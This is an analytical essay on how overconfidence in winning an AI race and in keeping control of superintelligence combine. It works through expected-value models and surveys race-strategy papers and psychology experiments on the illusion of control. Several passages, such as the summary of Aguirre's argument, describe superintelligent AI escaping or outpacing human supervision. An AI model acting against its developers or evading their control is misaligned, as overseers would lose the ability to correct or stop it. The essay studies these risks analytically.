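# The illusion of control over powerful AI, and how it combines with confidence in winning the AI race

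## Two separate beliefs: getting there first and keeping control

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build artificial intelligence (AI) advanced enough to give them a decisive military or economic advantage over everyone who arrives later. Most writers have in mind superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Some Americans have proposed running such a race deliberately. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that such a race defeats its own purpose.

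An actor that races to build powerful AI relies on two beliefs: that it will get there first, and that it will be able to control what it has built. The word "race" makes it easy to forget about control, because it suggests that the work ends at the finish line, when the winner must still control its AI. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their influence over events. If AI developers or governments are prone to this illusion and are also too sure of winning, they may race when they would do better to hold back.

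### One decision, two forecasts

Suppose a company with one serious rival is offered an agreement under which neither races and each gets a guaranteed share of the benefits (S). If the company refuses, there are three possible outcomes. The company could build the AI first and keep control of it, which is a controlled win (V). The rival could build it first and keep control, which is a controlled loss (L). Or whichever builds it first could lose control, which is a catastrophe for both (−D).

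The directors want two numbers before they choose. Confidence in winning (p) is the company's estimate of the probability that it builds powerful AI first. Confidence in control (c) is its estimate of the probability that the AI, once built, acts as its developer intends and that the developer can correct or stop it.

The staff would have to estimate p and c from different evidence. For p, they would compare their chips, power supply, money and researchers with the rival's. For c, they would look at how the company's models behave in tests, whether they behave the same way outside tests, and how well the engineers understand why. If the rival went bankrupt overnight, p would jump to nearly 1, while c would stay the same, although the company would have more time to improve it. If someone instead published a reliable method for controlling superintelligence, free for anyone to use, c would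 rise and p would hardly change.

Each number can be high or low, and the sensible conduct differs in all four cases.

| | High confidence in control | Low confidence in control |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence in winning** | Race. The agreement looks like giving away most of a prize. | Slow down and spend the lead on control, or sign. Arriving first at something uncontrollable is worth nothing. |
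| **Low confidence in winning** | Sign, or bargain for a larger share. Failing that, hinder the leader. | Press for a halt that binds everyone, since a rival's accident is as deadly as one's own. |

An actor that is sure of winning but unsure of control has an argument for racing anyway, at least for a while. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of its lead for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, replied that this plan assumes China would not attack before the US benefited from its lead, and that the US government would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. An actor that expects to lose poses a different danger. Katzke and Futerman point out that a nuclear-armed state that foresees a rival's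 decisive victory has a reason to strike the rival's data centres first, and that believing it could still win is one thing that might restrain it.

The table also leaves out what happens if the actor abstains and somebody else does not. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure that it can control it, so it accepts a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it counts a Chinese success as no better than the disaster. A state that cares above all about its own survival therefore builds. This reasoning involves no illusion, but it favors building only if c, the chance of keeping control, is above 80%. If the true figure is 75%, a government that believes it is 90% will build the system when, by its own values, it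 should not.

Racing does not show that an actor overrates its control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials could estimate their chance of keeping control correctly and still race, because they think losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI would be very bad.

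The two forecasts are separate, but the outcomes are connected. Skipping a round of safety tests makes a company faster and its system less trustworthy, which raises the true chance of winning and lowers the true chance of keeping control. A long lead can improve the chance of keeping control if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. In the simplest calculation, the value of racing depends on the chance of winning (p) multiplied by the chance of keeping control (c), so an actor that raises one at the expense of the other may gain nothing.

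### Three ways to be overconfident

Ellen Langer, the psychologist who named the illusion of control, defined it in 1975 as expecting one's own chance of success to be "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". In her lottery experiments, people were more reluctant to part with a ticket they had picked themselves. Later researchers often ask people directly how much influence they have over an outcome, so the term now covers overestimating either one's chance of success or one's influence.

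Langer's wording is broad. A company that puts its chance of winning at 80% when the facts support 40% satisfies it as well as a company that makes the same mistake about control. To tell these errors apart one needs a finer vocabulary, and Don Moore and Paul Healy supplied it in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008). They found that psychologists had been using one word for three things:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance, chance or control above its true level. A student who expects eight right answers out of ten and gets six has overestimated.
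- Overplacement is rating oneself above others by more than the facts warrant. The same student overplaces herself if she thinks she came top and in fact came in the middle.
- Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate. She is overprecise if she is nearly sure that her score lies between seven and nine.

Confidence in winning involves a comparison with rivals. A laboratory can judge its own progress perfectly and still set p far too high because it underrates its competitors, an error called overplacement. Confidence in control concerns one's own power over a system, regardless of competitors, and the corresponding error is overestimation. A company may have the best safety team in the industry and still have a system that the team cannot stop. The two errors need separate evidence, because proof that executives overrate their firms against competitors would not show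 whether they also overrate their control over what the firms build.

Overprecision can affect either forecast. When a director hears "c is 90%", the figure could come from long testing or be a guess that could as well have been 60%. The difference matters a great deal if the company can wait and test, because someone who is already certain of the figure sees no reason to test it. It would not matter if the company had to make one irrevocable choice today and cared only about the average result.

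### Control over what?

Control here means control over the AI itself. Katzke and Futerman describe losing it as no longer being able to meaningfully constrain a superintelligence's behaviour, even if it began to act in ways nobody intended. Loss of control, which has probability 1 − c, means that the AI acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can neither correct nor stop it.

Some cases fall between keeping and losing control. If a system misbehaves and its developer shuts it down, that counts as keeping control. A system that behaves well but that nobody could stop is harder to classify. Its developer has the benefits of control only while the good behaviour lasts, and a split between c and 1 − c doesn't show how fragile that is.

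Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, sets a higher bar. In *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that "meaningful human control" requires people to be able to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Someone who puts c at 90% with only the off-switch in mind may therefore disagree with Aguirre less than it seems from the numbers. He distinguishes control from alignment, which means having goals that match what people want, and complains that writers often confuse the two. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, examine what such control is and observe that academics, AI companies and governments all discuss its loss.

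The phrase "illusion of control" is also used in a different sense in this debate. Paul Triolo's 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, is about American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Triolo argues that the restrictions, which began in October 2022, did not prevent Chinese firms from building advanced models, and he cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases in late 2024 and early 2025. He never defines the phrase or uses it after the title, but it presumably refers to the US government's belief that it can control a rival's progress. If that belief is false, it raises p. The belief has no direct bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, although Triolo thinks the quarrel over chips has blocked cooperation on safety.

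The value of c also leaves open who would give the orders. Katzke and Futerman stress that a perfectly controlled superintelligence would give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign ones. A controlled win for a company's leadership might be a defeat for the democracy it operates in, so there is reason to ask whose value any estimate of V measures.

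### Who has kept the two beliefs apart

Most writers who discuss misplaced confidence in control make claims about the technology or about states' situation, and few treat that confidence as a feature of human psychology.

The psychological claim is Andrew Critch's. In 2018 Critch, an AI researcher, drafted a list of biases for a research agenda called *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. A prospective co-author asked him to take it out, for fear that computer scientists would not know the field it came from, and he published it only years later. Critch wanted to know how a team could release an AI that humanity was unable to stop without realising what it had done. The team might fail to notice that the system had such power. Here he names the illusion of control, along with scope insensitivity, the tendency of intuitive judgements to stay much the same when the stakes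 grow by orders of magnitude. Or the team might know how powerful the system was and overrate how well its goals fitted with human survival. For that case he adds three more:

- escalation of commitment, which is persisting with a failing course of action, a habit that researchers have documented in software teams;
- the mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like what they see often;
- optimism bias, by which people think themselves less at risk than their peers.

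Critch picked effects that he believed had survived psychology's replication crisis. All of his evidence comes from outside AI development, so he describes ways developers could go wrong without having observed any of them doing so. He grants that scope insensitivity could make people overrate a risk as easily as underrate it, and that a deceptive system could fool an unbiased engineer. His list omits motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits us, which is odd given how much a developer stands to gain from a high c. He writes only about control and does not ask whether the same people overrate their chances of winning.

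Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that each racer assumes it would be the best holder of the power and would not lose control of it. *Control Inversion* disputes the belief about control with arguments about the machines, which would be faster and more strategic than people. Even a well-disposed superintelligence would think too quickly and too deeply for human supervision to mean much. Aguirre compares the supervisor to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. Competition also pushes developers to delegate more and check less. He concludes that whoever builds superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic and so a participant in the race, wrote in *Import AI 435* that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

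If Aguirre is right, c is close to zero on the present path and anyone who reports a high figure is mistaken. Their confidence would then be an illusion in Langer's sense, but this would not explain why they hold it. Aguirre does allow that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and extended gradually, might in theory remain under control.

Rendall and colleagues identify three separate dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and whoever succeeds may lose control. The first and last correspond to 1 − p and 1 − c. Their argument is mainly strategic, but they also make two psychological claims. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so underestimate the danger of losing control of it. They also fear that success in aligning AGI would make people complacent, as decades without nuclear war have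 made them complacent about deterrence. These claims are plausible, but they are supported by a historical analogy and not by experiments. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence at all. If they are right, an American estimate of p is based on a race that Americans have partly imagined.

Katzke and Futerman make a purely strategic case against racing, which assumes that nobody suffers from an illusion. For the sake of argument, they accept the racing advocates' premises that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. They describe three barriers between a state and victory: war with rivals, loss of control, and the concentration of power at home. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that the premise of a decisive advantage makes it more likely. An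 advantage becomes decisive if capabilities advance too fast for others to catch up or intervene, and that is also when methods of control are least likely to keep pace. They concede in a footnote that a slow and steady lead could also become decisive, but think this improbable because rivals would see it coming.

From this they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other holds back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Verification can sustain restraint in a trust dilemma because neither side wants to cheat when it knows the other is complying.

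This conclusion depends on how governments see the dangers. A government that puts the combined risk of war, lost control and upheaval at home near zero will value a controlled win above its guaranteed share, and will want to race even against a rival that has stopped. It will believe that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and if inspectors prove that the rival has stopped, that will only confirm that it can race unopposed. An inflated c pushes a government towards that view, although fear of war or of a coup at home could still hold it back. The rational states in Katzke and Futerman's argument do not make this mistake. Whether real states do is a psychological question that the argument cannot settle.

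## How the two errors combine in the expected value of racing

Suppose the company choosing between racing and an agreement assigns values to the possible outcomes. The figures here are illustrative, not measured, and different figures would give different answers, but a worked example makes it easier to see which error causes the harm. A controlled win (V) is worth 100 to the company, a controlled loss (L) 20, and the guaranteed share (S) 50. The harm from a catastrophe (D) is 300. The company's true chance of winning (p) is 0.5 and its true chance of keeping control (c) is 0.7, where "true" means what the best available evidence would support. The directors believe that p is 0.7 and c is 0.95.

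To find the expected value of racing, they multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add the results. If the total is above 50, they race.

### Counting only a controlled win

The simplest calculation gives a value of zero to everything except a controlled win:

value = p × c × V

With the true figures, the expected value of racing is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, so the company should sign the agreement. If the directors overrate only their chance of winning, they calculate 49. If they overrate only their control, they calculate 47.5. In both cases signing still looks slightly better, so they sign. If they make both mistakes, they calculate 66.5 and race.

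The directors have inflated p by a factor of 1.4 and c by a factor of about 1.36. These errors multiply in this calculation, so their estimate of the value of racing is 1.9 times too high. A strategist who is somewhat too hopeful about rivals and an engineer who is somewhat too hopeful about safety can together produce a decision that neither would have produced alone. The numbers in the example were chosen to show this. With a guaranteed share of 45, either error alone would have been enough to make the directors race, and with a share of 70, even both together would not have been.

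Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same product to ask whether two powers would keep to an AI treaty that special chips help to verify. They set the value of keeping the treaty at 1. A state gains by cheating if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) > 1

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. Their "doom" includes war and misuse as well as loss of control, so 1 − P(doom) covers more than c does. In their own example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the treaty and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state should then cheat only if it puts its chance of winning above 74%.

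The same rearrangement explains why the company needs both errors before it races. Winning is worth twice its guaranteed share. At the true c of 0.7, it would have to put p above 0.71, and the directors' inflated figure is 0.7. At a c of 0.95 the bar drops to 0.53, which the inflated p clears and the true p of 0.5 does not. If c is below 0.5, no amount of confidence in winning is enough. (Aarne and Petrie give this last threshold as a P(doom) above 1/U(W). That agrees with their formula only when winning is worth exactly twice the treaty, as it happens to be here. The general threshold is 1 − 1/U(W).)

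The simple product treats losing to a rival as exactly as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes a similar simplification. A winner's prize shrinks the more often it chose the unsafe option, while a loser gets no prize and bears no risk. That may suit two firms racing to sell a faulty device, but an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous to the loser as to the winner.

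### Adding defeat and catastrophe

If defeat and catastrophe have values of their own, the calculation becomes

value = c[pV + (1 − p)L] − (1 − c)D

The square brackets contain the average value of the race to the company if the winner, whoever it is, keeps control. The last term is the expected cost of catastrophe. For now, c applies to both sides.

| What the directors get wrong | Only a controlled win counts | Defeat and catastrophe count too |
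|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | −48 |
| Their chance of winning | 49 | −36.8 |
| Their chance of keeping control | 47.5 | 42 |
| Both | 66.5 | 57.2 |

The true value of racing is now well below zero, and the directors overestimate it by 105.2. The error about winning accounts for 11.2 of this and the error about control for 90. The remaining 4 comes from making both errors at once. This interaction equals

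(error in p) × (error in c) × (V − L)

or 0.2 × 0.25 × 80. It is small because the two errors reinforce each other only through the difference between a controlled win and a controlled loss. Catastrophe costs the company 300 whether it wins or loses, so its beliefs about who will win have no effect on that part of the sum.

The claim that "the biases multiply" is therefore exactly true only in the simplest calculation. When catastrophe would do great harm, the effects of the two errors nearly add, and the error about control accounts for most of the total. Starting from the true figures, each percentage point added to p raises the value of racing by 0.56, while each point added to c raises it by 3.6.

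Even a certain win would have a negative expected value for the company. At the true c of 0.7, it is worth 70 − 90 = −20, and it would be worth more than nothing only if c were above 0.75. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues more generally that a winner who has developed AI hastily is likely to deploy it before establishing control, so the expected value of winning is negative even for the victor.

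*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, derives the same threshold for a state whose rival has agreed to stop. Such a state gains by building alone only if its chance of catastrophe is below V/(V + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the most it should tolerate is 10%, and if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, 1%. One commenter objected that the ratio of D to V could be much smaller for the people who decide. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may live more or less forever if the race is won quickly, and die otherwise. Such a leader could have a reason to race without being mistaken about p or c, although few of their fellow citizens would have agreed to take the risk for that reason.

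The size of D also determines which errors change the decision. If the company would lose less than about 11 in a catastrophe, either error alone would lead it to race. Between 11 and 140, only the error about control would be enough by itself. Between 140 and 444, the range that includes the example, it takes both errors, and above 444 even both together are not enough. The error about winning can therefore change the decision despite its modest size. In the example, the directors' inflated c raises the value of racing from −48 to 42, and their inflated p then raises it above 50.

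In some models the two errors add together rather than interact. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, assigns a payoff A to the country that gets there first and B to the other. If either country has cut corners to go faster, the model subtracts the same amount from both payoffs for the harm of a catastrophe. A country that is too optimistic about both coming first and the size of that harm therefore makes two separate errors, which add together. The first country in this model still collects A, minus the harm, whereas a company that loses control of its AI in the example gets no prize. Multiplying p by c makes sense only if losing control means losing the prize. That assumption is more natural for superintelligence, since a developer that cannot direct its system has little to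 collect. Subtraction fits better for lesser harms, such as criminals misusing a system that still earns its developer money.

### When the rival's chance of control differs

A company has no particular reason to think that its rival would be exactly as good at keeping control. Call the rival's chance r. The value of racing is then

value = p[cV − (1 − c)D] + (1 − p)[rL − (1 − r)D]

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this formula to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the loss from a catastrophe to be larger than 1. In their model, a pausing state runs no risk of catastrophe and a racing state runs a 15% risk. The 15% is their judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no survey reported that figure. If c were 0.85 for both sides in the example, racing would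 be worth 6 to the company, which is better than −48 but still well below 50.

With separate chances of control, it is no longer obvious that the company should want to win. A higher p helps only if the first pair of square brackets is worth more than the second, which simplifies to

c(V + D) > r(L + D)

Suppose the rival's chance of control is 0.9. Winning is then better for the company than losing only if 400c exceeds 288, which requires c to be above 0.72. The company's true c is 0.7, so a higher chance of winning slightly lowers the value of racing, from −16 when p is 0.5 to −17.6 when p is 0.7. The company would gain more from a controlled AI of its own than from one built by its rival, but the rival's higher chance of control outweighs this.

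People who argue that "if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse" therefore need a belief about how likely their rival is to keep control of its AI, as well as confidence in their own engineers. If the company thought its rival was reckless and put r at 0.5, it would be better off winning as long as its own c was above 0.4. The argument also works if losing is bad enough. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States regards a Chinese success as no better than the disaster itself. That makes L equal to −D and the right-hand side zero, so winning is better than losing for any c above zero. But the condition only compares winning a race with losing one, so someone can accept "better us than them" and still think both outcomes much worse than an agreement.

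If the two sides are equally good at control, c and r cancel and the condition becomes V > L, which no longer includes the cost of catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory of the AI race on this cancellation. Tan argues that once a race is under way, a disaster that would hit both sides equally gives neither a reason to hold back, however large it is. Rational competitors then deploy systems whose expected value is negative, in what Tan calls the "suicide region". The company is in this position if it can no longer get an agreement and both sides have a 0.7 chance of control. It still tries to win, because winning is worth −20 and losing is worth −76.

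D still matters a great deal while the company can sign, because signing avoids the catastrophe. This is largely why Tan reaches a gloomier conclusion than Abraham and colleagues, who find that a high enough cost makes cooperation stable. As Tan points out, the countries in their model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's are already racing. Tan suggests sharing the prize, which narrows the gap between V and L, and penalizing only whoever deployed the faulty system, which stops the costs from cancelling. Nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, so it would have to deter in advance.

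Separating c from r also changes how the errors combine. Suppose that the directors overrate their own control but judge the rival's correctly at 0.9. An inflated p alone gives −17.6, an inflated c alone gives 34, and both together give 52.4, which is again just enough to make the company race. The total error is now 68.4. The error about control contributes 50 and the error about winning contributes −1.6, since on the true figures a better chance of winning is bad news. The interaction has grown to 20, because V + D has replaced V − L in its formula:

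(error in p) × (error in c) × (V + D) = 0.2 × 0.25 × 400 = 20

This is because the directors now think winning would make the world safer. They believe the risk of catastrophe is 5% if they win and 10% if their rival wins, when it is really 30% if they win. A higher chance of winning therefore seems to them to mean a lower chance of catastrophe. Each error increases the effect of the other far more than it does when the directors are equally wrong about everyone's control. How often the same people make both errors is a separate, empirical question.

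These calculations all hold p and c fixed, but racing changes both. Rendall and colleagues note that a race would probably leave less time to solve the alignment problem and divert resources from safety research, while the secrecy it encourages would hinder public debate about the risks. Suppose the company skips some tests, which raises its p from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers its c from 0.7 to 0.5, while the rival's chance of control stays at 0.7. The product p × c is 0.35 before and after, so skipping the tests makes no difference in the simplest calculation. In the full calculation, the value of racing falls from −48 to −92.8.

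The model Roussel and colleagues use includes a trade of this kind. When two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formula implies that one state can raise its chance of beating a pausing rival from 50% to about 82% by accepting the 15% risk. The model assumes that both states know how bad a catastrophe would be, so it does not cover a state that misjudges the harm. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about that harm to future work.

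### Risk aversion and the guaranteed share

So far the company has treated 50 for certain as no better than an even chance of 100 or nothing. Many people would prefer the certain 50. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems, describes an agent that would rather have $40 for sure than a half-chance of $100. Such an agent has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before.

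Suppose that the prize is 100 units of wealth, that the agreement splits it equally, and that the company's utility rises with the square root of its wealth. If the whole prize has a utility of 100, half of it has a utility of 10 × √50, or about 71. L and D are already utilities, so they don't change. With the directors' two errors, the value of racing was 66.5 in the simplest calculation and 57.2 with all the outcomes included. Both values are below 71, so the directors sign the agreement, even though they are as wrong as before about both winning and control. To prefer racing at a c of 0.95, they would have to estimate their chance of winning at more than about 0.88.

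Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, used this effect to argue for assured shares in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk given at a conference in London. He imagined that advanced AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold, and he used logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of one's resources is worth the same amount. If someone who starts with half of everything still owns half after the expansion, her utility rises by about 6.9. If she seizes 90%, it rises by about 7.5, which is less than a tenth more. Had resources grown by only 50%, seizing 90% would have raised her gain from 0.4 to 1.0 and left the other side much poorer than it began. Trying to take everything also provokes resistance, and Drexler concludes that this risk makes the attempt worth less than a reasonably fair share.

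Abundance supports this argument less than it appears to. With logarithmic utility, the difference in utility between owning half and owning 90% is the same however much there is to own. If an actor that fails to seize 90% is left with 10%, trying makes sense whenever the chance of success is above 73%, whether the world's wealth has grown by 50% or a thousandfold. Abundance matters when failure destroys the whole gain. If a failed attempt leaves everyone with only what they had at the start, trying makes sense above a 41% chance of success after 50% growth, but only above 92% after thousandfold growth. War and loss of control are failures of this kind, so Drexler's case is strongest against an actor that underestimates these risks.

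Drexler saw part of the difficulty himself. A footnote in his later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, compares doubling an income of $100,000 with getting $200 million instead of $100 million. The logarithmic formula gives both steps the same value, yet most people would care far more about the first. Drexler takes this as a sign that people value outcomes from their current position, from which the difference between two enormous fortunes looks small. He also allows that some goods, such as status, depend on having more than others, and that the desire for power over other people "remains problematic". That exception is a large one here, because a decisive advantage over rivals is power over other people, and it is much of what makes a controlled win attractive to a state.

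Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* assigns rough payoffs to the choice two great powers face between cooperation and domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. A state should then try for domination only if it is more than 97.5% sure of succeeding. Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no actor can justify great confidence in winning, let alone that much. New methods keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power, and governments do not know what their rivals have learned or stolen. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years. A risk of losing control raises the required confidence further. If c is 0.95, even a state certain to win would do better to cooperate.

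Much depends on rating cooperation at 95. Drexler concedes that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary", and a government that rated cooperation at 50 would be far more willing to gamble on racing. A leading state that thinks it deserves more than an equal split might accept a larger share, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state that is behind could offer concessions to persuade it to cooperate.

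The parties also have to expect to receive their share. Drexler thinks that most governments dismiss mutual security as impossible and so never weigh it against racing. Suppose the risk-averse company thinks the agreement might collapse and leave it with nothing. Its directors, still holding both mistaken beliefs, value racing at 57.2 and the share at 71, so they will sign only if they think the agreement has at least an 81% chance of holding.

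## How choice and signs of skill create a sense of control

The directors in the worked example went wrong mainly by overestimating their chance of keeping control. Psychologists have long had an explanation for this kind of mistake. In tasks that need skill, people choose how to proceed, become familiar with the materials, take an active part and often compete. Ellen Langer proposed that when a game of pure chance shares these features, people respond as if skill mattered and expect to succeed more often than the odds justify.

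Later experiments have cast doubt on the best-known part of this idea, the claim about choice. The idea appeals to people who worry about AI developers because those developers choose their designs, know their systems well, work on them every day and compete hard.

### Langer's experiments

Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) describes six studies, most of which added some sign of skill to a game that nobody could influence.

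In the famous second study, an experimenter went round offices selling $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their card, and 26 were handed one. Each card handed out matched one that somebody in the first group had chosen, so neither group ended up with more of the popular players. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back and asked people to name a price. People who had chosen their card wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for people who had been handed one.

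In the third study, people held one of 26 tickets, each marked with either a letter of the alphabet or an unfamiliar symbol. Two days before the draw, an experimenter phoned to offer them a different ticket with a 1 in 21 chance of winning. People who had chosen their ticket were less willing to switch, and so were people whose ticket had a letter on it. The sixth study tested involvement by giving some people the three numbers on their ticket one at a time over several days and giving others all three at once. When Langer offered both groups a ticket in a lottery with better odds, 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second.

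In the first study, which was about competition, thirty-six men each drew cards against an opponent. The higher card won, and the men could bet up to 25 cents on each of four rounds. The opponent was an actor who was confident and well dressed with some of the men, and awkward with others, with a nervous twitch and a jacket that was too small. The men who faced the awkward version bet more, although his nerves could not affect the cards. This result has more to do with confidence in winning than with confidence in control, since the men seem to have judged their chances by comparing themselves with a rival.

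In another paper from the same year, Langer and Roth added early success to the list of cues. They asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone appeared to get 15 right. People whose successes came mostly in the first half rated their ability higher than people whose successes came late or at random. The early-success group expected to get 54 right out of another 100, compared with 51 for the random group and 49 for the late-success group.

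### What a resale price can show

If people set their price by multiplying the prize by their chance of winning, those who had chosen their tickets must have thought them more than four times as likely to win. But people have other reasons for wanting to keep a ticket, and the experimenter asked only for a price, so the prices alone can't show how likely people thought they were to win.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, suggest two reasons why people might have asked a high price for a lottery ticket they picked themselves, even if they knew the odds exactly. Someone who picked a card with a favourite player on it may simply have liked the card. Giving the same card to someone who had no choice does not rule this out, because that person may have had no interest in the player. People may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket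 they had picked and it won.

Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, add that people tend to value things more once they own them and dislike giving up something they have paid for. These explanations are weaker because everyone in the study had bought a ticket for $1, so they account for the gap between the two groups only if choosing a ticket strengthens the feeling of ownership. Clark and Wohl also suggest that people may value a prize more if they feel they brought it about themselves.

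People in the third study who refused to switch to a ticket with better odds may not have held a mistaken belief. The new ticket would have raised their chance of winning only from 3.8% to 4.8%, so a little fondness for the old ticket, or a little fear of regret, could have been enough to make them keep it. The sixth study is stronger evidence of a mistaken belief, because the people who learned their numbers gradually also said they were more confident that their ticket would win.

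Presson (1997), in *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, found a more basic gap between Langer's definition and her evidence. Langer defined the illusion of control by reference to the objective odds, but she only compared groups with each other, never with those odds. When Sweeney, Benassi and Drevno repeated the coin-tossing experiment in 1980, people with early successes again made higher forecasts than people who had started badly, but their forecasts were not significantly above the 50 out of 100 expected by chance. Langer also never asked people how much control they thought they had.

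### Average effects, and how researchers measured them

Two meta-analyses have combined the results of many such experiments. The more recent, Stefan and David's *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), estimated an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75), which is moderate to large by the usual standards of psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person exposed to the cues scored higher than about 73% of the people who were not.

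The average covers several cues and several ways of measuring the illusion. Presson and Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis found smaller effects when researchers asked people directly how much control they had than when researchers inferred it from something else, such as a bet or a forecast. In a 1979 experiment, for example, Benassi, Sweeney and Drevno asked students to influence a die by concentrating on it. Students exposed to signs of skill reported more control than the others, but the two groups differed more in how confident they were in their performance.

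Langer's theory can explain this. She thought that drawing attention to chance would weaken the illusion, and asking people about control may do that. A less favourable explanation is that bets and prices also reflect liking, regret and enjoyment of the game, so they exaggerate how much control people believe they have. The meta-analyses do not settle which explanation is right. Their averages would also be too high if researchers tended not to publish failed experiments.

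Presson doubted that all these experiments measured the same thing. He gave 91 students three tasks: predicting coin tosses, trying to influence a die by thought, and judging how much pressing a key affected whether a light came on. Students who forecast more success with the coin also tended to claim more success with the die (a correlation of 0.37). Neither tendency was closely related to how much they overrated the effect of the key (correlations below 0.1). A test that identifies people who are too hopeful about a game of chance may therefore be a poor way to identify people who misjudge the effect of their own actions.

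### The failed replications

Researchers had trouble reproducing the effect early on. In the 1980s Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec tried to produce it with coins and dice, with little success. In 1995 Kühberger, Perner, Schulte and Leingruber reported four experiments that tried to replicate the findings of Langer and of Nichols and colleagues, and all four failed. A blog post, *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes them as saying that nobody in social psychology or decision theory had published a replication of Langer's Study 2, which was 20 years old when they wrote. Kühberger's team considered the effect highly volatile and suggested that other failures might have gone unreported.

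Wohl and Enzle (2002), in *The deployment of personal luck*, found that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and thought they were more likely to win. They proposed that people may treat luck as a personal quality they can use, much like a skill.

Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust. They then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, most of them online, and registered their plans in advance. In the first experiment, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, those who had picked their numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. In another experiment, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. The results were similar whether people chose before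 or after the draw, whether or not they could work out the odds, and whether they were choosing numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or identical-looking chocolates.

A measure that never detects anything may be insensitive, so Klusowski and colleagues repeated the betting game with numbers whose chances of winning ranged from 10% to 60%. Players knew each number's chance. Those who could choose their number bet 25 cents, and the others bet 20. When every number had a 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents. The measure could therefore detect the effect of real control, but it was fairly insensitive. Choosing the best number raised the average chance of winning from 35% to 60%, yet people who could choose bet only 25% more than those who could not.

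Any single experiment could have missed a small effect of choice, but probably not one as large as Stefan and David reported. For every measure in the first nine experiments, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.35 standard deviations or lower. The comparison is imperfect because their meta-analysis included other cues besides choice.

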